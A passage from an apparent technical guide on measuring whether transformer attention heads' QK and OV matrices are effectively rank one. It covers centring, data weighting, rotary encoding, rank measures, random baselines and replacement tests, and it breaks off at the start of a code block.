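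Suppose W_QK = σ u vᵀ. If b_Qᵀ W_K is a multiple c vᵀ of the same key direction, the score is (σ u·x_i + c)(v·x_j), so the bias only shifts the query gain and the head is still rank one. If b_Qᵀ W_K points in another direction, the augmented matrix has rank two. A rank-one claim about a head with query biases should therefore refer to the augmented matrix. Biases do not always matter much, however. *Copy Suppression* reports nearly identical results with and without them for the head it studied.

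The value 1 for the extra coordinate is arbitrary. If the coordinate were 10 and the biases a tenth as large, every score would be the same, but the bias entries in the matrix would shrink and its singular values would change. Weighting by the data, described below, removes this ambiguity.

On the OV side, the attention weights sum to one, so the value bias adds the same vector W_O b_V to the head's output at every position. TransformerLens moves this vector into the layer's output bias. Ahmad and colleagues instead keep it in an augmented OV matrix, where they also give each head an equal share of the layer's output bias, because they want to treat attention and feed-forward layers alike. Moving the vector out is better for a rank check, because a head with a rank-one W_OV and a value bias produces outputs along a line that need not pass through zero, and its augmented matrix would generally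 have rank two.

### Residual or token coordinates

The folded matrix acts on residual vectors, whose individual coordinates usually mean nothing to a reader. An alternative is to multiply by the embedding W_E, which has one column of length d per vocabulary token, and the unembedding W_U:

W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E scores each token against each other token, and W_U W_OV W_E gives each token's effect on each logit

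Both matrices have 50,257 rows and columns in GPT-2 small, but their rank is at most 64. The token version of the OV matrix needs its own centring because adding the same number to every logit does not change the model's predictions. TransformerLens does this by subtracting the mean over the vocabulary from W_U.

Token coordinates suit a first-layer head, whose input is a token embedding plus, in some models, a position embedding. For a model with both, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) splits the QK scores into a part that depends only on the tokens and a part that depends on position. In later layers, the residual stream also contains the outputs of earlier components, which W_E does not capture. A head that looks rank one on token embeddings alone may read several directions that only earlier layers write to.

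Token coordinates are easy to read but not always informative. *VISIT* (2023) reports low scores for aligning the outputs of W_Q and W_K with other hidden states in vocabulary terms. It notes that queries and keys are used only to compute attention scores and never enter the residual stream directly. Residual coordinates weighted by real inputs are the better default for measuring rank, and token coordinates can later help interpret a direction.

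### Removing what softmax ignores

Adding the same number to all of a query's scores multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which then cancels. A component of the QK matrix can therefore be very large and have no effect at all. Take three tokens whose scores, already divided by √d_head, are 10 everywhere plus 2 on the diagonal:

```
| 12  10  10 |     | 10.67  10.67  10.67 |     |  1.33  -0.67  -0.67 |
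| 10  12  10 |  =  | 10.67  10.67  10.67 |  +  | -0.67   1.33  -0.67 |
| 10  10  12 |     | 10.67  10.67  10.67 |     | -0.67  -0.67   1.33 |
```

The singular values of the matrix on the left are 32, 2 and 2. The leading term's share of the energy is 32² / (32² + 2² + 2²) ≈ 0.99, so the scores look rank one by this measure. The leading term, the first matrix on the right, has 10.67 in every entry, so it gives each token one third of the attention. The real head puts e² / (e² + 2) ≈ 0.79 of its attention on the matching token, and this preference comes entirely from the 1 per cent of the energy that the leading term leaves out.

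Subtracting each row's mean removes the first matrix on the right and leaves the second, whose singular values are 2, 2 and 0. The centred scores have rank two, and because the two nonzero values are equal, there is no leading direction to interpret.

Centring can also show that a head is rank one when its raw score matrix is not. If the scores are g_i b_j + h_i, where h_i depends only on the query, the score matrix generally has rank two, but the softmax output depends only on g_i b_j.

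Centring requires data, because the average is taken over keys and a weight matrix contains none. Let μ be the average input over key positions. The score x_iᵀ W_QK x_j is the sum of x_iᵀ W_QK μ, which is the same for every key, and x_iᵀ W_QK (x_j − μ), so subtracting μ from each key's input centres the scores. In a left-to-right model, each query has a different set of available keys, so a single μ is only approximately right for all queries. The constant part is likely to be large in practice. The forum post *understanding counterbalancing subtractions* collects evidence that residual-stream vectors in GPT-2, BERT and other models have a large mean.

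The queries must keep their mean. Suppose every query has a gain of exactly 1, so the head always attends to the tokens with the highest key scores, regardless of which token is attending. Subtracting the average query would leave nothing, even though the head has a consistent attention preference and its QK matrix could be rank one.

This case causes trouble for a published method. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, rank the SVD terms of each head by

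σ × √(variance of u·x over tokens × variance of v·x over tokens)

They reason correctly that a term in which all keys have the same reading only adds a constant. But the score is also zero when all queries have the same reading and the keys differ, and such a term does affect attention. The method still works well as a guide to compression. Removing terms in the layers it flagged lowered F1, a measure of answer accuracy, by at most 1.75 points, compared with up to 50 points for the same number of other layers in the same model. However, the method can miss rank-one heads that attend to the same kind of token from every position, and one would expect many rank-one heads to be of this kind.

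### Weighting by the inputs the head receives

The ordinary SVD gives the low-rank approximation with the smallest sum of squared errors over the matrix's entries. That criterion is right if inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, but real inputs are far from that. Suppose W_QK = diag(10, 1), so the first direction holds 99 per cent of the energy. If the inputs' first coordinate is usually small, with a mean square of 0.01 against 1 for the second, the first term typically contributes about 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 to a score and the second about 1. The second term then accounts for 99 per cent of the scores' mean square, so the raw SVD ranks the wrong direction first.

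The general method uses second-moment matrices: C_q is the average of x xᵀ over query inputs, and C_k the same over key inputs. If E is the difference between W_QK and an approximation to it, the average squared error in the score, over all pairings of a query with a key, is

average of (x_iᵀ E x_j)² = sum of squared entries of C_q^½ E C_k^½

where C^½ is the symmetric matrix whose square is C. The best rank-one approximation therefore comes from the SVD of C_q^½ W_QK C_k^½. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A3*, a method for compressing language models, prove this for any chosen rank.

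To return to the original coordinates, multiply the leading term σ u vᵀ by the inverse square roots:

rank-one approximation = C_q^(−½) (σ u vᵀ) C_k^(−½)

The head then reads C_q^(−½) u from queries and C_k^(−½) v from keys. These directions no longer have length one, and they need not be perpendicular across terms. But the readings of different terms are uncorrelated over the data and have a mean square of one, so σ² is the average squared contribution of a term to the score, before the division by √d_head. If the inputs never vary along some direction, such as the all-ones direction after layer normalisation, C has no inverse. One then either leaves that direction out or adds a small constant to C's diagonal.

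Weighting can be combined with centring by computing C_k after subtracting the mean key and leaving C_q uncentred, as *SAKI-RoPE* (2026) does. A3 centres neither, so it would fail on the example with scores of 10 and 12. If each token has its own coordinate and all three are equally common, both second-moment matrices are multiples of the identity, and the leading weighted term is again the constant one. Separate matrices for queries and keys matter even when both come from the same text, because in a left-to-right model an early position serves as a key far more often than a late one.

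*SAKI-RoPE* works with queries and keys rather than residual vectors, which makes the computation much smaller. The analyst records the head's queries and keys on a sample of text, subtracts the mean key, and forms their second-moment matrices Σ_q and Σ_k, which are 64 × 64 in GPT-2 small. The singular values of Σ_q^½ Σ_k^½ are the nonzero singular values of the weighted 768 × 768 matrix. The recorded vectors already contain the gains and biases, so comparing the two sets of singular values also checks whether the folding was done correctly.

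Writing W_QK in token coordinates, as W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, is itself a form of weighting. The result has the same nonzero singular values as C^½ W_QK C^½, where C = W_E W_Eᵀ. Every vocabulary token counts once in C, so a string that almost never occurs gets the same weight as "the".

The OV matrix acts on the averages the head forms, p_i = Σ_j A_ij x_j. A3 therefore takes the SVD of W_OV C_p^½, where C_p is the second-moment matrix of the p_i. Softmax does not remove anything here, but a large average output can still dominate the spectrum. It is worth repeating the SVD with the mean of p_i subtracted, to see whether the leading term carries information or only adds a nearly constant vector.

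The weighted spectrum depends on the text sampled. If a head mainly acts on rare inputs, such as closing brackets in code, the term for that behavior may look weak in a sample of news articles. A report of the weighted spectrum should therefore describe the sample and ideally include the raw spectrum.

### What compression methods find

Compression can test which terms matter, because removing those terms makes a model worse. Wong and colleagues compared A3 with CLOVER, which performs the same decomposition of the QK matrix without weighting. On MPT-7B, a model without rotary encoding, compression by 20 per cent gave a perplexity of 48.11 with CLOVER and 8.88 with A3 on one test set (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The gap was much smaller on the larger MPT-30B, at 11.52 with CLOVER and 7.71 with A3. In the smaller model at least, directions near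 the bottom of the raw spectrum clearly mattered to its predictions. Weighting only the query side or only the key side also gave better results than no weighting.

*AttSVD* (Abdali, Ko and Cameron, 2026) compresses the keys and values that a model stores while reading a prompt. It weights the keys by the second moments of the queries, and each value by the total attention its token receives. On an artificial head whose queries have little component along the strongest key directions, a rank-four SVD of the keys had a relative score error of 0.976 without the weighting and 0.267 with it. On a real head of the small model SmolLM2-135M, at half the full rank, the error was 0.141 without the weighting and 0.013 with it.

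Their results also suggest that keys have a lower effective rank than values. In Phi-4-14B, keeping 99.7 per cent of the energy required a rank of about 65 out of 128 for keys and about 127 for values. In the SmolLM2 head, the leading term held about 67 per cent of the energy for weighted keys and 36 per cent for weighted values. On this evidence, nearly rank-one QK matrices are likely to be more common than nearly rank-one OV matrices.

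This evidence is limited because the spectra are of activations on particular prompts, not of weights. Abdali and colleagues also do not centre the keys, so part of that 67 per cent may be an offset shared by all keys, which has little effect on the softmax output. By default, their method gives every head in a layer the highest rank any of them needs, so a value rank of 127 does not rule out individual heads with low-rank values.

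### Rotary position encoding

Under rotary encoding, the QK matrix becomes W_Qᵀ R_Δ W_K, where Δ = j − i is the key's offset from the query. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) describes R_Δ as a block-diagonal matrix that rotates successive pairs of head coordinates, each at its own frequency. The head therefore has a different QK matrix for every offset. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) points out that these matrices cannot vary independently, because they share one W_Q and one W_K.

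The simplest case is a head in which both factors are rank one, W_Q = a uᵀ and W_K = b vᵀ, where a and b have length d_head. Then

W_Qᵀ R_Δ W_K = (aᵀ R_Δ b) u vᵀ

The directions u and v are the same at every offset, and position affects the score only through f(Δ) = aᵀ R_Δ b, a sum of cosines with one frequency per pair of coordinates. The score is the product of a query gain, a key score and f(Δ). Such a head can easily attend to the previous token if f peaks at Δ = −1 and all tokens have similar positive readings along u and v. Attending to the previous token is hard for a rank-one head without rotary encoding.

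If only W_Q is rank one, the matrix is still rank one at every offset, but its key direction W_Kᵀ R_Δᵀ a changes with distance. If neither factor is rank one, a rank-one product at Δ = 0 guarantees nothing elsewhere. Consider a head with four inner dimensions and a two-dimensional residual stream:

```
       | 1  0 |           | 1  0 |
W_Q  = | 0  0 |     W_K = | 0  0 |
       | 0  1 |           | 0  0 |
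       | 0  0 |           | 0  1 |
```

The product W_Qᵀ W_K is diag(1, 0), which has rank one. At offset Δ, rotary encoding rotates the first two inner coordinates by Δθ₁ and the last two by Δθ₂, so the singular values become |cos Δθ₁| and |sin Δθ₂|. When both angles are near 90 degrees, the first singular value has fallen from 1 at Δ = 0 to nearly 0, and the second has risen from 0 to nearly 1.

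Sanyal and colleagues use the matrix at Δ = 0 to represent the matrices at all offsets. They argue that the rotations happen inside the head, so they cannot make it read residual directions that W_Q and W_K do not already read. In Llama-2-7B, truncating the four layers their method flagged raised perplexity only from 5.47 to 5.58, while truncating four others raised it to 8.11. This result supports using the Δ = 0 matrix to find layers with removable directions, but not to claim that a head is rank one, because that claim has to hold at every offset the head uses.

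Replacing a rotary head's W_Q and W_K with the factors of an SVD generally changes its scores at nonzero offsets, even if no term is dropped, because the new factors pair directions with different frequencies. A3 avoids this by keeping or discarding whole rotary pairs, a compromise its paper lists among the method's limitations.

For a rotary head, the mean should be subtracted from the final scores, after rotation, rather than from the keys before it. Rotation makes the term x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_Δ b_K vary with the key's position, so the key bias and the average key both have an effect. Sanyal and colleagues point out that a term with constant readings becomes a preference for certain distances. Although they say that dropping the term loses no information about content, that preference may be the head's entire function, as in the previous-token head above.

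The researcher should compute the spectrum at a range of offsets where the head puts substantial attention and compare the leading directions across them, because a head may be rank one at every offset without having the same key direction at all of them. If the queries and keys were recorded before the rotation, the spectrum at each offset comes from the SVD of Σ_q^½ R_Δ Σ_k^½, with Σ_k left uncentred.

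The OV matrix normally needs none of this. The design in *RoVE* (2026) is an exception because it also rotates values, so the OV matrix becomes W_O R_Δ W_V and needs the same treatment.

### Keys and values shared between heads

Many recent models save memory by sharing one set of keys and values among several query heads. In Qwen3-8B, 32 query heads share 8 sets. Each query head h still has its own QK matrix W_Q,hᵀ W_K and OV matrix W_O,h W_V, so the check can be run on each query head separately.

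Sharing W_K changes how to count the results. If the shared W_K is exactly rank one, every head in the group has a QK matrix of rank at most one, so four rank-one heads count as one fact about the model. If W_K has many directions, the heads can still be rank one for separate reasons, each using a different direction.

An SVD of the group's weighted QK matrices, stacked vertically, distinguishes these cases. A3 uses the same construction to find key directions that serve a whole group. If the stack is close to rank one, all heads with substantial scores rank keys along the same direction and differ only in their query gains. If each matrix is close to rank one but the stack is not, the heads rank keys along different directions. The same test works for OV matrices, where the heads share the read side.

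### Query-key normalisation

Some models normalise queries and keys inside the head, after the projection, to keep scores from growing too large. In the common form given by *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), each query is divided by its root mean square S_q and multiplied by learned gains γ_q, and likewise for keys. Without rotary encoding the score becomes

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ diag(γ_q) diag(γ_k) W_K x_j / (S_q(x_i) S_k(x_j) √d_head)

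The numerator contains a fixed matrix, and the gains fold into it as before. The denominators depend on the inputs, so the score is no longer bilinear, and doubling an input does not double the score. S_k also depends on W_K itself, so most rewrites of the factors that would otherwise leave the head unchanged now change it.

If the matrix in the numerator is σ u vᵀ, the score is still a constant times the product of a query number, (u·x_i)/S_q(x_i), and a key number, (v·x_j)/S_k(x_j). The keys therefore have the same order for all queries with positive gains, and no more than two different keys can ever score highest, whatever the query. But the key number also depends on S_k, which measures the size of the whole key, so two tokens with equal readings along v can have very different scores.

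If W_K itself is rank one and there is no key bias, every key is a multiple of one vector, and dividing the key by its own size leaves only the sign of that multiple. Except when readings are very close to zero, the head can then distinguish only tokens with positive readings from tokens with negative ones. This is an extreme case of the drawback of QK-normalization that *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) describes, the loss of much of the token-specific information carried by the lengths of queries and keys.

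For these models, it is more reliable to analyse normalised queries and keys recorded from real text, with the rotation applied if there is one, because the numerator's spectrum alone does not describe how the head scores tokens. A low-rank result then describes the head's scores on that text and should be reported as such.

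## Measuring how close a matrix is to rank one

A prepared QK or OV matrix in GPT-2 small has at most 64 nonzero singular values. How close the matrix is to rank one depends only on its singular values, which are called its spectrum. Computing the spectrum takes a few lines of code, but summarising it in one number is harder because two common measures can differ by a factor of 30 on the same head.

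### Computing the spectrum from the thin factors

One could multiply out the 768 × 768 product and take its SVD, but this wastes time and memory. The TransformerLens documentation for *FactoredMatrix* warns that the full product takes a lot of computation and can use a lot of GPU memory. Wang calculates that the full products for every head of Pythia-6.9B would take 137 GB.

QR factorisation avoids the problem. It writes a tall matrix as B R, where the columns of B have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and R is small and square. Applied to both factors of the QK matrix, it gives

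W_Qᵀ = B_q R_q and W_Kᵀ = B_k R_k, so W_QK = B_q (R_q R_kᵀ) B_kᵀ

The core R_q R_kᵀ is only 64 × 64. Multiplying by B_q and B_k preserves lengths and angles, so the core has the same nonzero singular values as the full matrix. In Python:

```
B_q, R_q = qr(W_Q.T)            # 768 x 64 and 64 x 64
B_k, R_k = qr(W_K.T)
U, s, Vt = svd(R_q @ R_k.T)     # s holds the 64 singular values
u1, v1 = B_q @ U[:, 0], B_k @ Vt[0]
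```

For the OV matrix, W_O and W_Vᵀ replace W_Qᵀ and W_Kᵀ. The number of operations grows with d × d_head² instead of d³, which reduces it by a factor of 144 in GPT-2 small. There are also 64 values to plot, without the hundreds of near-zeros that the full product adds.

The code should receive W_Q and W_K after they have been prepared. Both already include the normalisation gains, and a query bias becomes an extra column of W_Q, with a matching column of zeros in W_K. Weighting by the data replaces W_Q with W_Q C_q^½ and W_K with W_K C_k^½.

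Some measures don't need an SVD. Let G_Q = W_Q W_Qᵀ and G_K = W_K W_Kᵀ, both 64 × 64. Wang shows that the sum of the squared singular values is the trace of G_Q G_K, and the sum of their fourth powers is the trace of (G_Q G_K)². This helps when scanning thousands of heads. However, the eigenvalues of G_Q G_K are the squared singular values, so in single precision, rounding error obscures any singular value a few thousand times smaller than the largest. Wang runs all decompositions in double precision, which takes little compute at this size.

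### Measures that disagree

Two invented heads, A and B, both have d_head = 64. Head A has one singular value of 10 and 63 singular values of 1. Head B has singular values of 10 and 5, and its other 62 are zero.

| Measure | Formula | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the top two | σ₁ / σ₂ | 10 | 2 |
| Energy share | σ₁² / Σσ_k² | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Stable rank | Σσ_k² / σ₁² | 1.6 | 1.25 |
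| Participation ratio | (Σσ_k²)² / Σσ_k⁴ | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Entropy rank, from squares | exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k), p_k = σ_k² / Σσ_l² | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| Entropy rank, from values | exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k), p_k = σ_k / Σσ_l | 53 | 1.9 |

Head A is much closer to rank one than Head B by the ratio σ₁/σ₂, but Head B is closer by every other measure. For Head A alone, the results range from a stable rank of 1.6 to an entropy rank of 53 out of 64. "Effectively rank one" therefore means little unless the author names the measure.

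The ratio σ₁/σ₂ uses only the two largest singular values, so it would still be 10 if Head A had 10,000 singular values of 1. It helps judge whether the leading direction is well defined. A small change to the matrix can tilt that direction by an angle of roughly the change's size divided by σ₁ − σ₂.

The energy share measures how much of the matrix the leading term accounts for. If it is 0.61, replacing the matrix with its leading term leaves a squared error of 39 per cent. The stable rank is the reciprocal of the energy share, so reporting both adds no information. A post on the mathematics blog kexue.fm compares the stable rank with a version without squares, Σσ_k / σ₁, which would be 7.3 for Head A. The stable rank takes less computation because it needs only the matrix's entries and its largest singular value, whereas the version without squares needs every singular value.

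The participation ratio counts directions, giving more weight to the large ones. It lies between the stable rank and the square of the stable rank. At a stable rank of 1.1, for example, it is between 1.1 and 1.21. For a head that is nearly rank one, it therefore adds almost no information beyond the energy share.

Entropy rank gives small singular values much more weight. Head A's 63 small values barely affect σ₁, but together they make its singular values look almost evenly spread. The measure is useful for estimating how much of the head's capacity is in use, but it can mislead about whether one direction dominates.

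Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, shows that three of these measures belong to one family. If p_k is each direction's share of the squared total, the family is

D_q = (Σ p_k^q)^(1/(1−q))

D_q approaches the entropy rank from squares as q approaches 1, equals the participation ratio at q = 2, and approaches the stable rank as q goes to infinity. A higher q gives the large shares more weight, and D_q never rises as q increases, so the three values for Head A fall from 9.7 to 2.6 to 1.6.

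Del Giudice recommends the entropy version for general use and advises against the stable rank because it ignores everything about the spectrum except the largest share. This advice is sensible for describing a whole dataset, but the objection mostly doesn't apply to a rank-one claim, which depends on the largest share.

He also warns in his tutorial against reading an effective dimension as a description of shape. An ellipsoid can have an effective dimension of exactly two without resembling a flat disc. Similarly, Head A has one strong direction and 63 equally weak ones, although its participation ratio of 2.6 could suggest two or three important directions.

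### Singular values or their squares

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, define effective rank as the entropy rank computed from the unsquared singular values, but many later authors use the same name for the version with squared values. Roy and Vetterli prove that their effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and that scaling, transposing or rotating the matrix leaves it unchanged. They also remark that these properties hold, with minor changes, when the singular values are normalised in other ways.

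The difference is easy to overlook because Roy and Vetterli's formula often appears in work on covariance matrices, whose singular values are variances and therefore already squared quantities. Del Giudice cites their measure as the same one he computes from covariance eigenvalues, which is correct for covariance matrices. For a weight matrix, the two versions can give very different values, such as 53 and 9.7 for Head A.

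Roy and Vetterli interpret effective rank using random vectors whose variance along the k-th direction is σ_k. They show that it is the average number of coefficients needed to describe one such vector when many are encoded together. If an OV matrix's inputs vary equally in all directions, its outputs have variance σ_k² along the k-th direction, so the version that uses squared singular values is the one that counts dimensions of the head's output.

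The original version of effective rank can be well above 1 even for a matrix that is almost rank one by energy. One of Roy and Vetterli's examples is a 4 × 4 matrix with a correlation parameter ρ, whose singular values at ρ = 0.9 are 3.61, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.01. The leading term holds 99.4 per cent of the energy, but the effective rank is about 1.5.

"Effective rank" has a third meaning in the software library cr.nimble, where the function effective_rank returns the number of singular values above a tolerance. The default tolerance is close to the limit of floating-point rounding, so the function would return 64 for Head A and for nearly any trained head in GPT-2 small.

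### What chance looks like

Even an energy share of 0.2 would be remarkable if a random head had a share of only 0.03. Drawing two 64 × 768 matrices of independent normal random numbers and running them through the same code as the trained factors gives a chance value for each measure, and a few hundred repetitions show how much that value varies. The standard deviation of the random numbers doesn't matter, because multiplying a matrix by a constant leaves all the measures in the table unchanged.

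The resulting spectrum is fairly flat. *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (2023) notes that suitably scaled random normal matrices are approximately orthogonal. If the rows of both factors were exactly perpendicular and equally long, the core R_q R_kᵀ would be a multiple of a rotation and all 64 singular values would be equal. Random factors only come close to this, so for large matrices with GPT-2 small's proportions, the squared singular values of the product should in theory lie between about 0.38 and 2.04 times their average.

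At these dimensions, a random head has approximately the following values:

- σ₁ is only 2 or 3 per cent larger than σ₂.
- The energy share is 0.03, for a stable rank of 32.
- The participation ratio is 55.
- The entropy rank is 59 from squares and 63 from values.

Head A's energy share of 0.61 is about 20 times the chance level, while its entropy rank of 53, computed from the singular values, is only modestly below chance. A researcher who used only the entropy rank could mistake a head with one dominant direction for an almost random one.

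The baseline depends on the shape of the factors. For large random matrices, the participation ratio is close to d_head / (1 + 2 d_head/d). In a standard model, d_head/d is one over the number of heads per layer, so the participation ratio is about 0.86 d_head with 12 heads and 0.94 d_head with 32. Comparing models therefore requires a separate baseline for each.

Comparing a head with random matrices of the wrong shape can make it seem unusually close to rank one. A random 768 × 768 matrix has a stable rank of about 190, while a random head with the correct inner dimension of 64 has about a sixth of that, purely because of its architecture. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which searches OV matrices for heads that map one word of a related pair to the other, uses full d × d matrices drawn from a normal distribution. These suit its question, which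 is whether such mappings arise by accident, but not a test of closeness to rank one. The search found no such mappings in the random matrices for five of six models, and only 5 for GPT-2 XL, compared with 250 in the trained heads.

The random factors should also go through the same preparation as the trained ones, especially the weighting by the data. If queries vary mostly along one direction e, then C_q^½ is close to a multiple of e eᵀ, and the weighted matrix C_q^½ W_QK C_k^½ is close to rank one for almost any W_QK, including a random one. The head's scores on that text do depend on one query direction, but because of the residual stream rather than anything the head learned. Comparing the trained head with random factors weighted by the same matrices separates the two causes.

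Weighting with too little text causes a related error. Del Giudice explains that the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix estimated from a sample are more spread out than the true ones, so small samples make data look lower-dimensional than they are. A head can look closer to rank one than it is for the same reason. If the measures change noticeably when computed on half of the tokens, the sample is too small.

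### Trained heads against the baseline

*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* (Angerami, 2026), a blog post marked as work in progress, compares the QK matrices of several language models with random ones. Angerami simulates products of Gaussian random matrices at GPT-2 small's dimensions and finds that their spectrum is somewhat wider than the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, the standard formula for the squared singular values of a single random matrix. A researcher who used that formula for a product would therefore mistake some values that are large by chance for learned structure.

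In GPT-2 small, the spectrum of head 6 in layer 7 closely follows the random baseline, while head 0 in layer 1 has a few values far above the rest. Most heads have participation ratios near the baseline, and the clearest exceptions are in the earliest layers. Larger models have lower participation ratios as a fraction of d_head. The random baseline rises with the number of heads, so the raw fractions understate how far these models are from chance.

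The post gives a typical ratio of about 4 between the largest and smallest squared singular values of a GPT-2 small head. This number needs checking, because the ratio for random factors of this shape is about 5. Most trained heads would then have slightly flatter spectra than random ones, and there is no obvious reason why training would cause that. In some larger models the ratio reaches the millions, and Angerami leaves open whether this is a numerical artefact. Neither result affects a rank-one claim much, because the ratio depends on the smallest singular value and a rank-one claim concerns the largest.

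Angerami interprets a spectrum near the baseline as a sign that training has not singled out any direction, and suggests that this may explain why GPT-2's attention patterns are hard to interpret. The interpretation is reasonable if it means only that no direction is much stronger than the others. But a head trained to find the farthest point on a sphere also has a flat spectrum, and its function is easy to describe. A spectrum doesn't show which directions a head uses or how its query directions pair with its key directions.

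Wang measures how strongly one head's output directions overlap with another head's input directions, and compares the overlap with what random rotations would produce. In GPT-2 small, 89 per cent of head pairs are more than two standard deviations from chance when the first head's output feeds the second head's keys. The directions in this model are therefore far from random, even though its QK spectra mostly look random.

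However, Wang's rotation baseline cannot test a rank-one claim. It rotates a trained matrix while keeping all its singular values, so every rotated copy has exactly the same energy share as the original.

### Initialisation, seeds and other heads

When the model's initial weights are available, they make a better baseline than simulated ones because they reflect the initialisation the developers used. The Pythia models come with public checkpoints from throughout training, but Wang found that the branches labelled step 0 and step 16,000 for Pythia-2.8B contain the final released weights. Anyone who used that step 0 branch as a baseline would conclude that training had not changed the spectrum. Checking that the two sets of weights differ before comparing them would catch this error.

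The scale of the initial weights can affect how close a trained matrix is to rank one. In *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025), transformers that started with smaller weights had more pronounced low-rank structure in their parameter matrices. A rank-one head may therefore be partly due to the initialisation, and a model trained on the same task from larger weights might not have one.

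For small models, the most direct way to find out whether the task regularly produces a rank-one head is to train several copies with different random seeds. Head 3 in one copy may not do the same job as head 3 in another, so one can either match heads by what they do or compare the distribution of energy shares across all heads. Finding one head with an energy share above 0.9 in each of five seeds is much stronger evidence than finding one in a single model.

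A head can be far above the random baseline without being close to rank one. In GPT-2 small's dimensions, the energy share of a random head varies so little that a share of 0.04 would be about ten standard deviations above chance, yet the leading term would miss 96 per cent of the energy. Overlaps between heads present the same problem. Nearly half of GPT-2 small's head pairs lie significantly above the rotation baseline, so Wang selects notable pairs by comparing them with other pairs of the same kind in the same model. Energy shares can be compared in the same way. A head with a share of 0.7 is not unusual if the median head in its model has 0.65, even though both are far above chance.

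### Thresholds and what to report

No cut-off for "effectively rank one" works for every head. A common practice is to keep enough components to explain 80 or 90 per cent of the variance, which Del Giudice describes as a simple and often arbitrary rule of thumb. He reports that parallel analysis, which compares each component with its counterpart in random data, is among the best-performing alternatives. But it counts the components that stand out from noise, and a trained head's weaker components may be small without being noise.

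Softmax creates a further problem for any fixed threshold on the energy share. Suppose two heads have weighted and centred QK matrices with an energy share of 0.95. In the first head, the centred scores have a root mean square of 10, so the remainder has a root mean square of 10 × √0.05 ≈ 2.2. An error of that size in one key's score changes its attention weight relative to the other keys by a factor of about 9. In the second head, the scores have a root mean square of 1 and the remainder 0.22, so the relative weight changes by only about 25 per cent. The rank-one description could therefore be badly wrong for the first head but adequate for the second.

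A QK result should therefore include the remainder in score units. For the weighted matrix, this is

√(Σ_{k≥2} σ_k² / d_head)

The energy share and σ₁/σ₂ are the most useful pair of measures to report. The energy share gives the size of the remainder outside the first singular direction, and the ratio helps show how that remainder is distributed. With an energy share of 0.8 and 64 singular values, the ratio can range from 2, where one other direction holds the entire remainder and the matrix is exactly rank two, to about 16, where the remainder is spread evenly over 63 weak directions. The participation ratio and the entropy rank would make a poor pair, since Angerami found them largely redundant across GPT-2 small's heads.

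It is best to plot the full spectrum as well, up to d_head and on a linear scale, because a logarithmic scale shrinks the gap between the first value and the rest. A linear scale flattens the small values, so a second, logarithmic plot helps if they matter to the argument. The axis label should make clear whether the plot shows singular values or their squares.

To interpret any of these numbers, a reader needs to know the baseline and how the matrix was prepared. A short but complete report for an invented head could read: "The QK matrix includes the normalisation gains and query bias, with keys centred, and is weighted by 100,000 tokens of web text. Its energy share is 0.93, compared with 0.11 for random factors prepared in the same way and a median of 0.35 for the model's other heads. The ratio σ₁/σ₂ is 6.2, and the remainder is 0.4 in score units."

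## Testing the rank-one version in the running model

Even when a head's matrix has one dominant singular value, replacing the matrix with its leading rank-one term can substantially change the model's predictions. The spectrum describes only the matrix, but the head's effect on predictions also depends on which inputs reach it and on how the softmax and later layers respond to errors.

### How a small remainder can matter

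Dropping every term of a QK matrix except the first changes the score of key j for query i by

e_ij = x_iᵀ (Σ_{k≥2} σ_k u_k v_kᵀ) x_j / √d_head

up to a sign. The remainder stretches no vector by more than σ₂, so if ‖x‖ is the length of x,

|e_ij| ≤ σ₂ ‖x_i‖ ‖x_j‖ / √d_head

Attention depends on differences between scores. If each of a query's scores changes by at most δ, the difference between any two of them changes by at most 2δ, and the ratio of their attention weights changes by at most a factor of e^(2δ).

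Suppose a head with d = 768 and d_head = 64 has a first singular value of 10 and 63 others of 0.5. The ratio σ₁/σ₂ is 20 and the energy share is 0.86. After layer normalisation, inputs have a length of about √768, so the score error can be as large as 0.5 × 768 / 8 = 48. The ratio between two attention weights could then change by a factor of up to e^96, or about 5 × 10⁴¹, so the bound allows almost any change in the attention pattern.

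Random inputs give a much milder result. If the coordinates of x_i and x_j are independent with variance 1, each term's root-mean-square contribution to the score is σ_k / 8. That is 1.25 for the leading term and √63 × 0.5 / 8 ≈ 0.5 for the others combined. Dropping the others typically shifts the difference between two keys' scores by about 0.7, which changes their attention ratio by a factor of 2. The leading term typically separates two keys by a factor of about 6, so the rank-one version would still roughly reproduce the head's attention pattern.

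The worst-case error is about 100 times the typical error, and we have to run the model to tell which is closer to the error on real text. The worst case is unlikely because it requires a query pointing entirely along u₂ and a key pointing entirely along v₂. But if each had a tenth of its squared length in those directions, the error would still be 4.8, enough to change that key's attention weight by a factor of about 120 relative to a key with no error.

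Weighting the matrix by real inputs removes the assumption of randomness, but the result is still an average. A root mean square error of 0.5 could mean an error of about 0.5 everywhere, or 0.05 for 99 per cent of query-key pairs and 5 for the rest. For very small models, a proof can settle the question, and *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* derives performance guarantees for a model that finds the largest number in a list.

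Errors in the OV matrix are easier to bound because they don't pass through the exponential in the head's softmax. If p_i is the attention-weighted average of the inputs, dropping the OV remainder changes the head's output by at most σ₂′ ‖p_i‖.

### Replacing one matrix at a time

The test needs three runs: one with the QK matrix replaced, one with the OV matrix replaced, and one with both replaced. Replacing only the QK matrix tests whether one key score and one query gain are enough to determine where the head attends. Replacing only the OV matrix leaves the attention pattern intact, so any damage comes from the change in the information the head moves. The combined run is necessary because the two errors can interact. For example, a weighted OV term fits the averages that the original attention pattern produces, but replacing the QK matrix can change that pattern and therefore the averages.

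The replacement takes one line per matrix. Since W_QK v₁ = σ₁ u₁, projecting the keys' inputs onto v₁ leaves exactly the leading term:

```
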